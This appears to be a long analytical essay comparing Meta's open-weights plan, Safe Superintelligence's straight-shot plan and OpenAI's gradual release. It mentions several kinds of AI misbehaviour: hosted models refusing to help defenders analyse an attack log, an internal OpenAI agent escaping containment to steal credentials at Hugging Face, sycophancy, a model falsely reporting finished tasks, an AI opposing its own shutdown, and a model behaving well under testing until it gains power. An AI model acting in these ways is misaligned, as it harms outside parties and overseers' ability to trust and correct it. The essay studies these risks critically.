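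Zuckerberg expects wide distribution to improve cybersecurity. He argues that if only one person had a cybersecurity superintelligence, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to find and repair weaknesses everywhere. This is technically plausible because a programmer can write a fix once and send it to every copy of a program, and the attack no longer works against anyone who installs the fix. Developers can also search their own code for weaknesses before they release it. But an attacker needs only one unrepaired weakness, and many organisations take months to install fixes.

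Recent evidence supports both sides. In early November 2026, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The project that maintains Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Officials had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws.

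Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining automated hacking tools made for authorised security tests with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. These tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. But they exploited no new weaknesses and were easy to detect, and the NCSC said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

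By Kapoor and colleagues' standard, the finding is good evidence that AI has made familiar attacks cheaper and faster. It doesn't establish how much open models added, because the NCSC did not separate them from resold access, and an attacker who lost one might switch to the other. A hosting company can close a reseller's account, but nobody can recall a downloaded model. The attackers' choice of tools was consistent with the NCSC's forecast that most threat groups would repurpose commercial and open-source models in the years to 2027.

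Zuckerberg is probably right that defenders will have more compute in total, since governments and large technology companies own far more chips than criminals do. But a small clinic can't call on the government's data centres when an attack starts. Defenders also face obstacles that compute doesn't remove. In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, endorses an old maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker's agent can try ten thousand things and fail at almost all of them, but a hospital can't let a defensive agent restart its machines so freely. According to Martin, Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, partly because autonomous defence isn't yet reliable enough.

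The premise also fits awkwardly with Zuckerberg's wish for a balance of power that favours individuals. If police and armed forces must always have more compute than the people they guard against, the balance favours the state. Zuckerberg can reply that voters and courts restrain the state, but then democratic institutions provide much of the safety he attributes to distribution.

His main example of open models in defence is Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, which was attacked in July 2026. He writes that companies like it relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an open model with helping the investigation, but not with repairing the flaws. It reports that an autonomous agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through internal systems over a weekend. Staff wanted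 AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but the hosted models they tried first blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the models' safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines and did in hours what would usually take days.

The episode still supports Zuckerberg's argument, because people who had the weights could work when customers of hosted services could not. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware, but added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, went further and saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble.

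The attack came from an internal OpenAI agent that was supposed to be in an isolated test environment, according to Platformer. Keeping the agent private had not protected Hugging Face, which fits Zuckerberg's warning about models that labs keep for themselves. But OpenAI had failed to contain the agent, and giving it to millions of people would not have made it easier to contain. Labs can also give defenders special access without a general release, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with powerful models. These schemes help the organisations that a lab selects in advance, which probably don't include most small companies.

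### Biological misuse

Defending against an infectious disease takes much longer than fixing a software flaw. A phone maker can send a repair to a billion devices overnight. In 2020, scientists developed Covid-19 vaccines at record speed, yet the virus spread for about eleven months after its genome was published before Britain and the United States authorised the first ones. Most of the world waited longer.

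Zuckerberg is more cautious about biology than about cybersecurity. In Meta's essay, he calls for humility because there are few precedents. He writes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a major problem, perhaps because cybercrime is more profitable. He wants labs to keep reducing the risk in their models, and governments to control dangerous materials and speed up new treatments. He would adjust the strategy if harmful examples began to appear.

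The historical record is less reassuring if past attackers lacked skill rather than motive. In the 1990s, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and a wish to kill many people. It tried and failed to use anthrax and botulinum toxin, and killed people with nerve gas instead. A model that supplied the missing expertise could make a similar group more dangerous.

Evidence about how much models help attackers has dated quickly. In a RAND exercise published in January 2024, teams that planned a biological attack with a language model produced plans about as viable as those of teams with only the internet. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems. Making a weapon also takes materials and manual skill, so Zuckerberg is right to emphasise physical controls,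 but those controls would have to work against everyone who had the model.

Zuckerberg's plan to adjust after the first harmful examples also suits open weights poorly, because the adjustment would not reach copies that people had already downloaded. Platformer's columnist objects that he never explains how he would handle "a harm we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. The case for distributing cybersecurity tools therefore doesn't apply to biology. Developers could publish models that are good at programming and leave dangerous biology out of the training data, although a downloader with the right data could restore some of that knowledge.

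### Whether trust shows alignment

Zuckerberg believes most labs use alignment to enforce a central set of values. Meta instead defines alignment as helping each person achieve their own goals. Zuckerberg argues that people won't adopt agents they don't trust, and won't trust agents that act against their interests. So if billions of people are using and scrutinising personal agents, he concludes, developers must have solved alignment to individuals' interests.

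The step from interests to trust is weak, because people trust an agent that *seems* to serve them. Suppose an agent always books a pleasant hotel but favours hotels that pay it a commission. Its user comes home satisfied and never learns about the cheaper, better place it left out. Even millions of satisfied users wouldn't reveal the bias, because each sees only the hotel the agent chose.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model excessively agreeable, to the point of endorsing bad ideas. Users who tried the update before launch had seemed to like it, which hid the fault at first. Mass use then helped expose the fault as users posted absurd examples, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

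Meta's own products are a harder case for Zuckerberg. Billions of people adopted Facebook and Instagram. Yet Brandtzaeg recounts that a New Mexico jury found Meta had deceived users about how safe the platforms were and had enabled abusers to sexually exploit young people, which led to a $375 million penalty. A judge later ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address the harm. Luyt points to Myanmar, where UN investigators documented Facebook's role in spreading hate speech. People kept using the products throughout, and many of those harmed in Myanmar may not have been users.

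Meta's business model is another reason for doubt. PPC Land, a trade publication about online advertising, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in Zuckerberg's essay and no mention of advertising, which brings Meta more than $59 billion a quarter. An agent that knows a person's plans and makes their purchases would be very valuable to advertisers. Users would find it hard to tell if Meta sold influence over its agents, though none of this proves that it will.

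Zuckerberg's best reply is the argument he made in September 2026, according to Yank-Jacobs (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, that market competition gives AI companies good enough incentives to keep their products under control. Customers leave products with frequent, obvious faults, but markets work less well when a fault is rare or hidden, or when it harms somebody other than the customer. For example, an agent that helps a landlord harass his tenant is perfectly aligned with the landlord, who is the customer. Tests that set a user's interests against an advertiser's, or against Meta's, would be much better evidence of alignment than how many people use the agent. Outsiders could run such tests most thoroughly if they had the weights.

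### Owning weights and using Meta's agent

Meta would keep authority over its agents because most people would use them as a hosted service. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* supports the aim of wider access but objects that "access is not power", and Brandtzaeg calls the result an illusion of decentralisation.

A parent suing Meta over harm to her child might prepare the case with a lawyer agent that Meta hosts. Even if a private mode hid her notes, Meta could still alter the agent during the trial, so she might sensibly prefer a weaker model whose weights are on her own computer.

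Zuckerberg's argument depends on this independence, because people can check one another only if their systems don't all fail together. If a billion agents run on one hosted model, a single update can change all of them, so they provide far fewer than a billion separate checks. Zuckerberg partly accepts this when he writes that several frontier labs with different values would improve the balance. Open weights also help, because people can alter their copies in different ways, though the copies may still share faults from the original training. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agrees with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important, and sees it as protection against AI-assisted attacks on voting and benefits systems. Lane also warns that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its designs, even fully open ones (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word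 essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

Several critics doubt Zuckerberg's motives. Yank-Jacobs finds his praise of decentralisation ironic because Meta is one of five companies that own two-thirds of the world's compute. Dave Lee of Bloomberg, quoted in The Week's *Meta* (2026), wrote that Meta lacked an "all-powerful closed AI model" only because it had failed to build a competitive one. Meta has since partly confirmed Lee's view by withholding the weights of Muse Wonder, which Yank-Jacobs describes as one of the most capable models. But a company interested only in closed models would hardly have published Muse Spark Open. Zuckerberg's motives affect whether Meta will follow his argument when openness costs money, though not whether the argument is sound.

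### Openness and the control problem

Zuckerberg treats safety mainly as a question of who has power over whom. Platformer's columnist considers this the most worrying part of the essay, because a lab may also fail to control its own systems. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, makes a similar criticism. Chan and Ortutay reported that he noted AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies at least three times, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. Aguirre wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development.

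The philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed the conflict between these concerns in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He separated the political problem, which is how to ensure that whoever has advanced AI uses it for the common good, from the control problem, which is how to make the AI do what its developers intend. Openness may help with the political problem, because a small group is less likely to monopolise a technology that others can copy. But it may make the control problem worse, because rivals who can copy the leader's work stay close behind, and the leader loses its advantage if it stops for several months to make a system safe.

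Bostrom distinguished openness about code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the near term, since more people could use the knowledge, and he especially favoured openness about safety techniques. A developer could follow much of this advice without publishing the weights of its most powerful model.

Zuckerberg describes the same competitive pressure in Meta's essay but draws a different conclusion. He writes that labs copy innovations within months, that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable", and that delaying American releases by a month could risk the country's lead. If he is right, a careful developer has very little time to investigate a worrying result. Supporters of openness can fairly reply that closed labs race too, so secrecy doesn't guarantee caution. But publishing the weights of a leading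 model would remove part of whatever lead a cautious developer had.

### Losing influence without a dominant system

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose power even if nobody monopolises AI and every agent does what its user asks. Economies and states have served people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Culture has depended on people to create it and pass it on. If AI does these jobs more cheaply, companies and governments have reasons to use it, and those that refuse may fall behind. Institutions would then have less reason to serve people, because they would need them less.

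Changes in one area can reinforce changes in another, even if no AI system seizes power or disobeys anyone. A government that collects most of its revenue from automated companies has less need to keep ordinary taxpayers content. Those companies can use their profits to influence the law, and AI-made media can persuade voters to accept the result.

Personal agents could speed this up. A shopkeeper who checks each of her agent's decisions may lose customers to one who lets his agent set prices and negotiate with suppliers all night. She can keep her formal authority over the agent, but using it may cost her sales. The agents may balance one another even as their owners make fewer of the decisions.

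Zuckerberg argues that AI will be used more for invention than for automation, because compute will always be scarce and will be better used for valuable inventions than for jobs that people already do. This is a reasonable argument that some jobs will remain, but it doesn't show that they will pay well. If an AI system can do a task for one dollar's worth of compute, an employer has little reason to pay a person much more. Meta's recent record isn't encouraging either. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg cut 8,000 jobs earlier in 2026 in response to the company's turn towards AI.

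Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future, and people may notice the trend in time to resist it. Political influence also doesn't depend entirely on work. Pensioners have considerable power in many democracies because they vote, although their societies still need other people's labour. Personal agents could give voters more influence by reading public budgets, explaining proposed laws and connecting people who have the same complaint. Zuckerberg's plan would do most to prevent gradual disempowerment if people used their agents in this way, and if the company hosting them could not quietly discourage it.

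## Safe Superintelligence's plan to build without products first

Safe Superintelligence calls itself a "straight-shot" lab, meaning that it works directly towards superintelligence without first releasing a commercial product. Its plan is close to the scenario that worries Zuckerberg most, in which a laboratory trains a powerful model and keeps it for itself. OpenAI has defended the opposite policy, gradual release, in which a developer puts successively stronger systems into public use so that problems show up while they are still small.

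### Why the founders wanted no products

Safe Superintelligence argues in its founding statement that products distract a company from safety and that competition exposes its safety work to short-term commercial pressure. It treats safety and capability (how much a system can do) as technical problems that researchers should solve together. It concludes that a company with a single goal can improve capability "as fast as possible", keep its safety work ahead, and "scale in peace".

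The founders had seen the tension between safety and products at OpenAI. Jan Leike, who co-led safety work there with Sutskever, criticised OpenAI when he resigned for letting safety "take a backseat to shiny products", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company* (2024).

Suppose a laboratory discovers in March that its new model sometimes says it has finished a task when it hasn't. Fixing this would take three months, and a rival plans to launch in April. A company with customers may lose many of them if it waits, while SSI would lose only time. SSI would still feel some pressure, because researchers who think a careless rival might build superintelligence first have a strong motive to hurry.

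Sutskever explained the technical side in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025). He thinks the basic weakness of current models is that they are much worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to unfamiliar situations. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at it, but has a less successful career than a classmate who practises for 100 hours and has a better feel for the subject. He suggested that alignment may be difficult for the same reason, because a model's grasp and pursuit of human values are both fragile. If so, one discovery about generalisation would make a system both more capable and safer. He said these questions were still unanswerable and declined to describe his ideas in detail.

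This is a reasonable hypothesis, but better generalisation could also make a system worse. If training gave it a slightly wrong aim, it would pursue that aim competently in every new situation. Capability could also arrive before safety, and SSI would then have to pause to keep its promise. The founders did not explain how they would measure whether safety or capability was ahead.

The argument for building without products first also needs two unstated premises: that a company can establish that its system is safe before outsiders use it, and that investors will keep funding the company until it does.

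Investors have been patient so far. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said the company was focusing on research and the answer "will reveal itself". Few start-ups valued at $32 billion could give that reply. In August 2026, Globes reported an unattributed estimate that some investors were pressing him to show progress towards a product. Their patience will matter more as SSI grows, because a very large computer costs far more than a few dozen researchers, and a company without sales has to go back to investors whenever money runs low.

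### Testing without outside users

A small company would struggle to find rare faults by hand. If a fault appears in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent tests is:

chance of seeing the fault = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault appears once in a million conversations, testers have a 26 per cent chance of seeing it in 300,000 conversations and a 95 per cent chance in three million. If SSI had 50 employees who each held 100 test conversations a day, they would need 600 days to reach three million, while users of a popular chatbot would hold that many in less than a day.

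SSI can automate its tests, so the number of conversations need not be a serious obstacle. The harder problem is that the formula is valid only if the tests resemble real use. Members of the public, including bored teenagers, fraudsters and people going through a divorce, will try things that no tester imagined.

Patel raised a similar objection with Sutskever. He couldn't think of another field of engineering where people had made the final product safer mainly by thinking about how to make it safe. Aircraft crash less often than they did decades ago, and bugs in Linux are harder to find, because people used these things, noticed the failures and corrected them.

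The comparison works for faults that society can survive and repair. After an air crash, investigators recover the wreckage and the industry changes its designs. But engineers had to learn to prevent accidental nuclear explosions without having any to study. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence could be irreversible, its developer would have to rule that failure out before release. A very capable system might also recognise a test and behave well until it had more power. Neither early customers nor SSI's staff would discover this from its behaviour alone, so researchers would need to understand what was happening inside the model. SSI may have made progress on this, but it has published no research that outsiders could check.

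Sutskever replied that even a straight-shot company would release its system gradually, and that the only question was what it released first. He imagines superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who is eager to learn but doesn't know much yet, rather than a finished mind that can already do every job. Copies of it would become programmers or doctors and learn partly by trial and error at work.

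This makes it much harder to establish safety in advance. SSI could examine the student thoroughly before its first day at a hospital, but not what it would learn there over the following year. Patel pointed out that copies in different jobs might also pool what they learned, which people can't do. The combined system could then become superintelligent in practice after release, even without doing any AI research to improve itself.

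### OpenAI's case for gradual release

OpenAI argued for gradual release in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is its term for AI that is generally smarter than humans. OpenAI said that releasing weaker versions first would leave developers with fewer situations where they have only one chance to get things right, and would give people and governments time to see the benefits and harms for themselves, adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes were fairly low. It also wrote that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, which is close to SSI's belief that safety and capability belong together.

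OpenAI's later statement, *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), explains the assumption behind the policy. OpenAI used to imagine AGI as a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. On that view, developers can only practise for that jump, so they should treat today's systems with more caution than their power seems to justify. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It repeated the policy in *Our principles* (2026), which holds that society has to deal with each new level of capability in turn.

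OpenAI cites GPT-2, a language model it at first withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse, as an example of the older, more cautious approach. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues that the company released GPT-2 in stages and was therefore already following the gradual approach, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. If he is right, gradual release can begin quite cautiously. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worries that people will remember only that OpenAI looked silly, without working out exactly why withholding the model was a mistake.

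OpenAI's reasoning is sound as long as each system resembles the one before it, but Sutskever doubts that this will continue. He told Patel that current methods would make some progress and then "peter out", and that nobody yet knew how to build the system that would really matter, which he expected in 5 to 20 years. Competitors' models have improved quickly in the year since, with no obvious sign of stalling. But if he is right, experience with today's chatbots will be of limited help with the system he expects. That weakens the case for SSI to sell an ordinary chatbot, and it also makes a sudden launch of the new system more dangerous, because the public would have had no experience of anything like it.

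Sutskever had moved towards gradual release by the time of the interview. When Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot, he answered "Maybe". He still liked the idea of escaping the "rat race" of the market, but he said the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time and because there was a lot of value in having the most powerful AI out in the world, where people could see it. He argued that watching an AI do something remarkable is a different experience from reading an essay about powerful AI, which is easy to put aside. He said he now placed more importance on releasing AI incrementally and in advance, and that this "may back-propagate into the plans of our company".

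Sutskever expects visibly powerful AI to change people's behaviour. He thinks fierce competitors will begin to collaborate on safety, governments and the public will want to act, and AI companies will become much more "paranoid". He may be right, but gradual release could also make people react less, since each new system would seem only slightly stranger than the last. Early in the same conversation, Sutskever said that people get used to things pretty fast, although he was talking about the enormous sums that companies invest in AI.

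### Whether releases speed up the race

OpenAI accepts that gradual release has a drawback. In its 2023 statement, it listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the dangers that could eventually make it change its plans. A successful product shows competitors what is possible, attracts money to the whole field and pays for the developer's next model. Within weeks of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red", and Google opened its own chatbot to the public the following March.

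Sutskever partly agrees. He told Patel that a release would not show rivals how to copy a new method, but they would learn that something different was possible and start trying to work it out. By staying silent, SSI has therefore probably kept some useful information from its competitors.

Critics also doubt that a developer in a race will slow down when it needs to. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares OpenAI's statement to a hypothetical promise by ExxonMobil to do everything environmentalists want, but only once climate change becomes a real threat. SSI invites some of the same suspicion because, although it avoids the pressure of products, it has promised to advance capability as fast as possible, and outsiders have only its word that safety will stay ahead.

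Secrecy can even speed up a race, because competitors have to guess at each other's progress. In the late 1950s, American politicians feared a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that did not exist, and their fear helped to speed up American missile building. NVIDIA's announcement in July 2026 could affect other AI companies in a similar way, because they learned from it that the chipmaker had seen SSI's research and decided to invest, but not what the research was or how far it had got.

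One lab that releases nothing can't do much to slow competitors that release new models every few months. The main benefit of SSI's plan is internal, because nobody at SSI has to choose between fixing a safety problem and meeting a launch date. But without products to examine, few outsiders would know if SSI ignored a safety problem.

### Powerful models kept inside a company

Several works published in 2025 argue that a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, described three ways this can happen in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. A thief can steal the weights, an employee can misuse the model, and the model can act against its developer's intentions while it works on the company's computers. A safety test just before release would come too late to prevent any of these.

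*AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, considers what happens when a company uses its best models to do AI research. Each generation of models then helps build the next, possibly much faster than people could. A misaligned model might pass its faults on to its successors, and the company might gain enormous power before any government noticed. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies extend their safety policies to internal use, control which people and systems can use the strongest models, and share some information with governments.

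In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that AI could replace the people whose cooperation a leader now needs to seize power. A few executives with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it to plan, persuade and break into computer systems, or secretly train it to be loyal to them.

The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face was a much smaller case, but it showed that a system can harm outsiders before they can use it.

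These dangers also exist at companies that release their models gradually, because they too have their newest model to themselves for a while. Under a straight-shot plan, though, the gap between the best private system and anything the company has shown the public keeps growing until the end. SSI's small size means that fewer employees can leak or misuse a model, but also that fewer people can monitor its systems. A team of about 50 would find it hard to keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. There is no public evidence that SSI has a model this dangerous, or that it has been careless with the ones it has.

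### An AI that cares about sentient life

In the interview, Sutskever argued that companies should try to build an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life", meaning all beings that can feel, including animals and perhaps some AI systems. He thinks this might be easier than building one that cares only about humans, because the AI would itself be sentient. He argued that people understand others partly by using the same parts of the brain they use to understand themselves, and that their empathy for animals seems to be a by-product of this. An AI that recognised other sentient beings as similar to itself might come to care about them in the same way.

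This argument has two weak steps. Nobody has established that AI systems are or will be sentient, and understanding someone's feelings doesn't guarantee kindness towards them, since skilled con artists also understand feelings well. Human empathy for animals isn't a reassuring precedent either, because most people who love dogs also eat pigs. Sutskever acknowledged that some would say this empathy isn't strong enough.

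Patel also argued that if AI systems are sentient, most sentient beings will eventually be AIs, because there could be trillions or even quadrillions of them. Eight billion people would make up about 0.8 per cent of sentient beings alongside one trillion AIs, and about 0.0008 per cent alongside a quadrillion. Patel therefore doubted that this was the best criterion if the goal was human control. Sutskever replied that Patel might be right, but that the idea had merit and belonged on a short list for companies to consider.

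The number of beings affected matters if the system adds up everyone's interests and gives each being equal weight. Suppose a government wants to shut down a data centre that runs ten million sentient AIs, because there is a 1 per cent chance that they will cause a disaster that kills 100 million people. The shutdown would save one million human lives on average. A system that counted the loss of each AI like the death of a person would therefore oppose it, and might refuse to help. If the operators saved the AIs and could restart them later, the system might regard the shutdown as more like sleep than death. Even so, human authority would depend on how the system answered a difficult philosophical question. Because software is easy to copy, people could also give their side more weight by making more AIs.

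Caring for someone is also different from obeying them. A good animal shelter cares about its dogs but doesn't let them decide when to leave. An AI that cared only about humans could treat people the same way, so Patel's numbers make an existing problem worse. Societies usually separate moral concern from political authority. Children have rights but cannot vote, and laws protect animals without giving them political power. Care for sentient life wouldn't produce this separation by itself, but developers could try to build it into an AI, so that the AI considered every sentient being's welfare but left certain decisions, including its own shutdown, to human institutions.

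It is also unclear how firmly SSI has committed to the idea. Later in the interview, Sutskever said the first real superintelligence should be aligned and should care for sentient life, care for people, be "democratic", or some combination of these, and that SSI was striving for this. But an AI that follows elections would often act differently from one that protects all sentient beings, such as when voters want cheap meat.

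### Capped power, and people merged with AI

Sutskever recognised that even a well-meaning superintelligence could be dangerous. If a sufficiently powerful system pursued a sensible goal such as care for sentient life very single-mindedly, he said, "we might not like the results". He thought capping the power of the strongest systems would help, perhaps through an agreement, but he wasn't sure how to do it. He also wondered whether developers should avoid building an AI that relentlessly pursues one reward, and compared this with the American government, whose three branches were designed to fight one another for ever.

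A cap on capability would limit SSI as much as anyone else. A company can't both advance capability as fast as possible and stop at an agreed cap, so somebody would have to decide when the cap took priority. SSI could set a cap for itself, but a cap on "the most powerful superintelligence" has to apply to competitors too. Sutskever expects several such systems to appear at about the same time, which would make an agreement more necessary and probably harder to reach.

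In the short term, Sutskever thinks things could go well if the first few very powerful systems care about people or sentient life. For the longer term, he considered a world in which everyone has an AI that does their bidding, much as Zuckerberg proposes. The AI would earn money for its owner, represent them in politics and send them a short report. The owner would reply, "Great, keep it up". Sutskever called this precarious because the owner would no longer be taking part.

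Sutskever's own answer was that people could become part AI, using a much more advanced version of the brain implants that Musk's company Neuralink makes. A person would then understand whatever the AI understood and be fully involved in its decisions. Sutskever said twice that he didn't like this solution, but he thought it was the answer to the long-run problem.

The implant might help people understand decisions without giving them control over those decisions. The company that made it might be able to update it, which would give the company authority over part of the customer's mind. People who refused the implant might fall behind those who accepted it, so the choice would be less free than it looked. Sutskever didn't discuss these problems, and nothing he said suggests that SSI is working on implants.

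### Sutskever's emails at OpenAI

Sutskever had been thinking about who should control advanced AI since OpenAI's first weeks. In January 2016, someone warned Musk that publishing AI research openly could be dangerous, and Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever's colleagues. In his reply, which the GitHub user sdan (2024) posted in full, Sutskever discussed a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves so fast that people have no time to react. He wrote that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind.

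Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup", according to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024).

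He seems to have kept this view. OpenAI listed him as an author when it published the quotation in March 2024, three months before SSI began, and SSI has shared no science. Under this arrangement, people could receive cheap medicines and other benefits without any say in what the developer built or when it stopped.

*Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) reproduces a second email, from September 2017, about power within the company. Musk and the other founders were negotiating over a new for-profit version of OpenAI, and Musk wanted to be its chief executive and to control it at the start. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote that his proposal could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them that he did not want to control the final AGI, but they did not think this was enough. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI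 dictatorship", so it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose to, especially when they could create one that prevented it.

They also rejected Musk's suggestion that their ability to resign was their greatest power. They argued that once the company was on track to build AGI, the company would matter more than any individual. They offered to give up shares and personal control and to make themselves easy to fire. They also admitted that the prospect of financial returns within two or three years had distracted them from the question of control. Musk ended the discussions nine minutes later.

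OpenAI published these emails during a lawsuit with Musk and had a strong incentive to choose ones that embarrassed him. The 2017 email also came out in the court case, as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reported, so its wording isn't in serious doubt. Sutskever had his own interest in limiting Musk's power, but the reasoning holds whoever is in charge, because it concerns what a structure would allow a leader to do, however good the leader's intentions are.

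Sutskever now runs a company that hopes to build superintelligence. By his own 2017 standard, his concern for safety doesn't settle whether anyone should trust SSI with it. Outsiders would need to know whether somebody could stop him, and SSI has not published rules that would show this. OpenAI still uses similar language about the industry as a whole. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 2026 principles contrast a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence with one in which people hold it in a decentralised way. If SSI's straight shot succeeded, one company would hold superintelligence at first.

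### Nvidia's chips and the expected first model

In November 2025, when SSI had raised $3 billion, Sutskever argued that it didn't need as much compute as its larger competitors. He said other laboratories had more money but spent much of it on engineers, sales staff, running products for customers, and research into product features. He added that important ideas had often started small. AlexNet, the image-recognition system he helped create in 2012, ran on two graphics processors, and the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 in any experiment. Patel replied that OpenAI alone reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments.

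Sutskever accepted that building the very best system takes more compute than testing an idea, and SSI now seems to be moving to that stage. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that SSI expects the tenfold increase in compute from its deal with NVIDIA to take 12 months. Neither company disclosed the size of NVIDIA's investment, but Globes put it at about $5 billion and thought NVIDIA would probably get it back through SSI's purchases of its chips. NVIDIA also announced that SSI would help it develop future computing hardware, so SSI now has a commercial partner, though still no customers for its AI.

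A month later, many people expected SSI to release its first model. According to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Gavin Baker, the investor whose prediction Globes reported, had said on a podcast in early August that SSI planned to release one that month. On 25 August, Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote that he had just gained access to a new model that would be the most important release of the year. He didn't name its developer, but his firm has invested in SSI, and people quickly linked the model to SSI. SSI does not seem to have announced a launch by early December.

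Other claims about the model are rumours. Globes quoted an unnamed Toronto researcher who wrote that a model from an anonymous company knew everything he had written in the past 15 years, but nobody has shown that the model was SSI's. Globes also reported speculation that SSI's model could update its own weights while reading a document, whereas ordinary models keep new information only for the length of a conversation. This would fit Sutskever's interest in systems that learn while they work, which may be why people found it believable. Baker and Casado had a financial interest in excitement about SSI.

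An early release would be hard to reconcile with the founding statement. As recently as July, the joint announcement with NVIDIA described SSI as a straight-shot lab with "one goal and one product". If SSI sold a language model that was well short of superintelligence, it would have a second product. Sutskever's remarks to Patel allow SSI to describe the model as the first stage in the gradual release of its one product. But any company could describe its chatbot as an early stage of superintelligence, so the term "straight-shot" would no longer distinguish SSI from other companies.

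A free research version for a few hundred testers would change SSI's plan less than a paid product would, because SSI could learn from outside use without depending on sales. Paying customers would expect reliable service and regular improvements. SSI would need compute to serve them and staff to support them, and would lose part of the advantage that Sutskever claimed over larger laboratories. Customer demand would also start to influence which problems its researchers worked on first. An early release would therefore remove some of the protection from commercial pressure that justified SSI's plan, but that would not make it a mistake, since it would let outsiders examine SSI's work for the first time.

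### Who would decide that the system is safe

SSI has never stated who would decide whether its superintelligence is safe enough to release. The decision could belong to Sutskever, the board, a committee of researchers, outside testers or a government. SSI also hasn't published the tests the system would have to pass or said what would happen if its own experts disagreed.

OpenAI's founders at least discussed this before they began. In November 2015, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity, and that researchers' employment contracts would mention the rule. OpenAI's 2023 statement called for independent audits before new systems came out, and for public standards on when a company should stop training a model or withdraw one from use. Such commitments can fail, as OpenAI's history shows, but outsiders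 can notice when a company breaks them.

The omission matters more at SSI than it would at a company with products. When a model is in public use, journalists, customers and academics can find faults that the developer missed or ignored. Under SSI's original plan, everyone who knew enough to dispute the decision would work for the company or have seen the system with its permission. They would also have spent years hoping for success, and many would probably own shares that a launch would make far more valuable.

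Approving the system once wouldn't be enough if it kept learning after its release. Suppose SSI's experts approve it in January, and by June ten thousand copies have worked in hospitals, banks and government offices and shared what they learned. The system in use would differ from the one the experts tested. Somebody would have to keep testing it, and would need the authority to withdraw it from customers who had come to depend on it.

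## xAI's argument that a truth-seeking AI would be safe

Safe Superintelligence has largely left open what its system would aim for, but xAI chose an aim before it had a product. Elon Musk argues that an AI whose main aim is to understand the universe would keep humanity alive because people are interesting. He argues separately that teaching an AI to lie makes it dangerous. Neither argument gives a reason to think people would control a superintelligence, and Musk doesn't expect that they would.

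### The mission in July 2023

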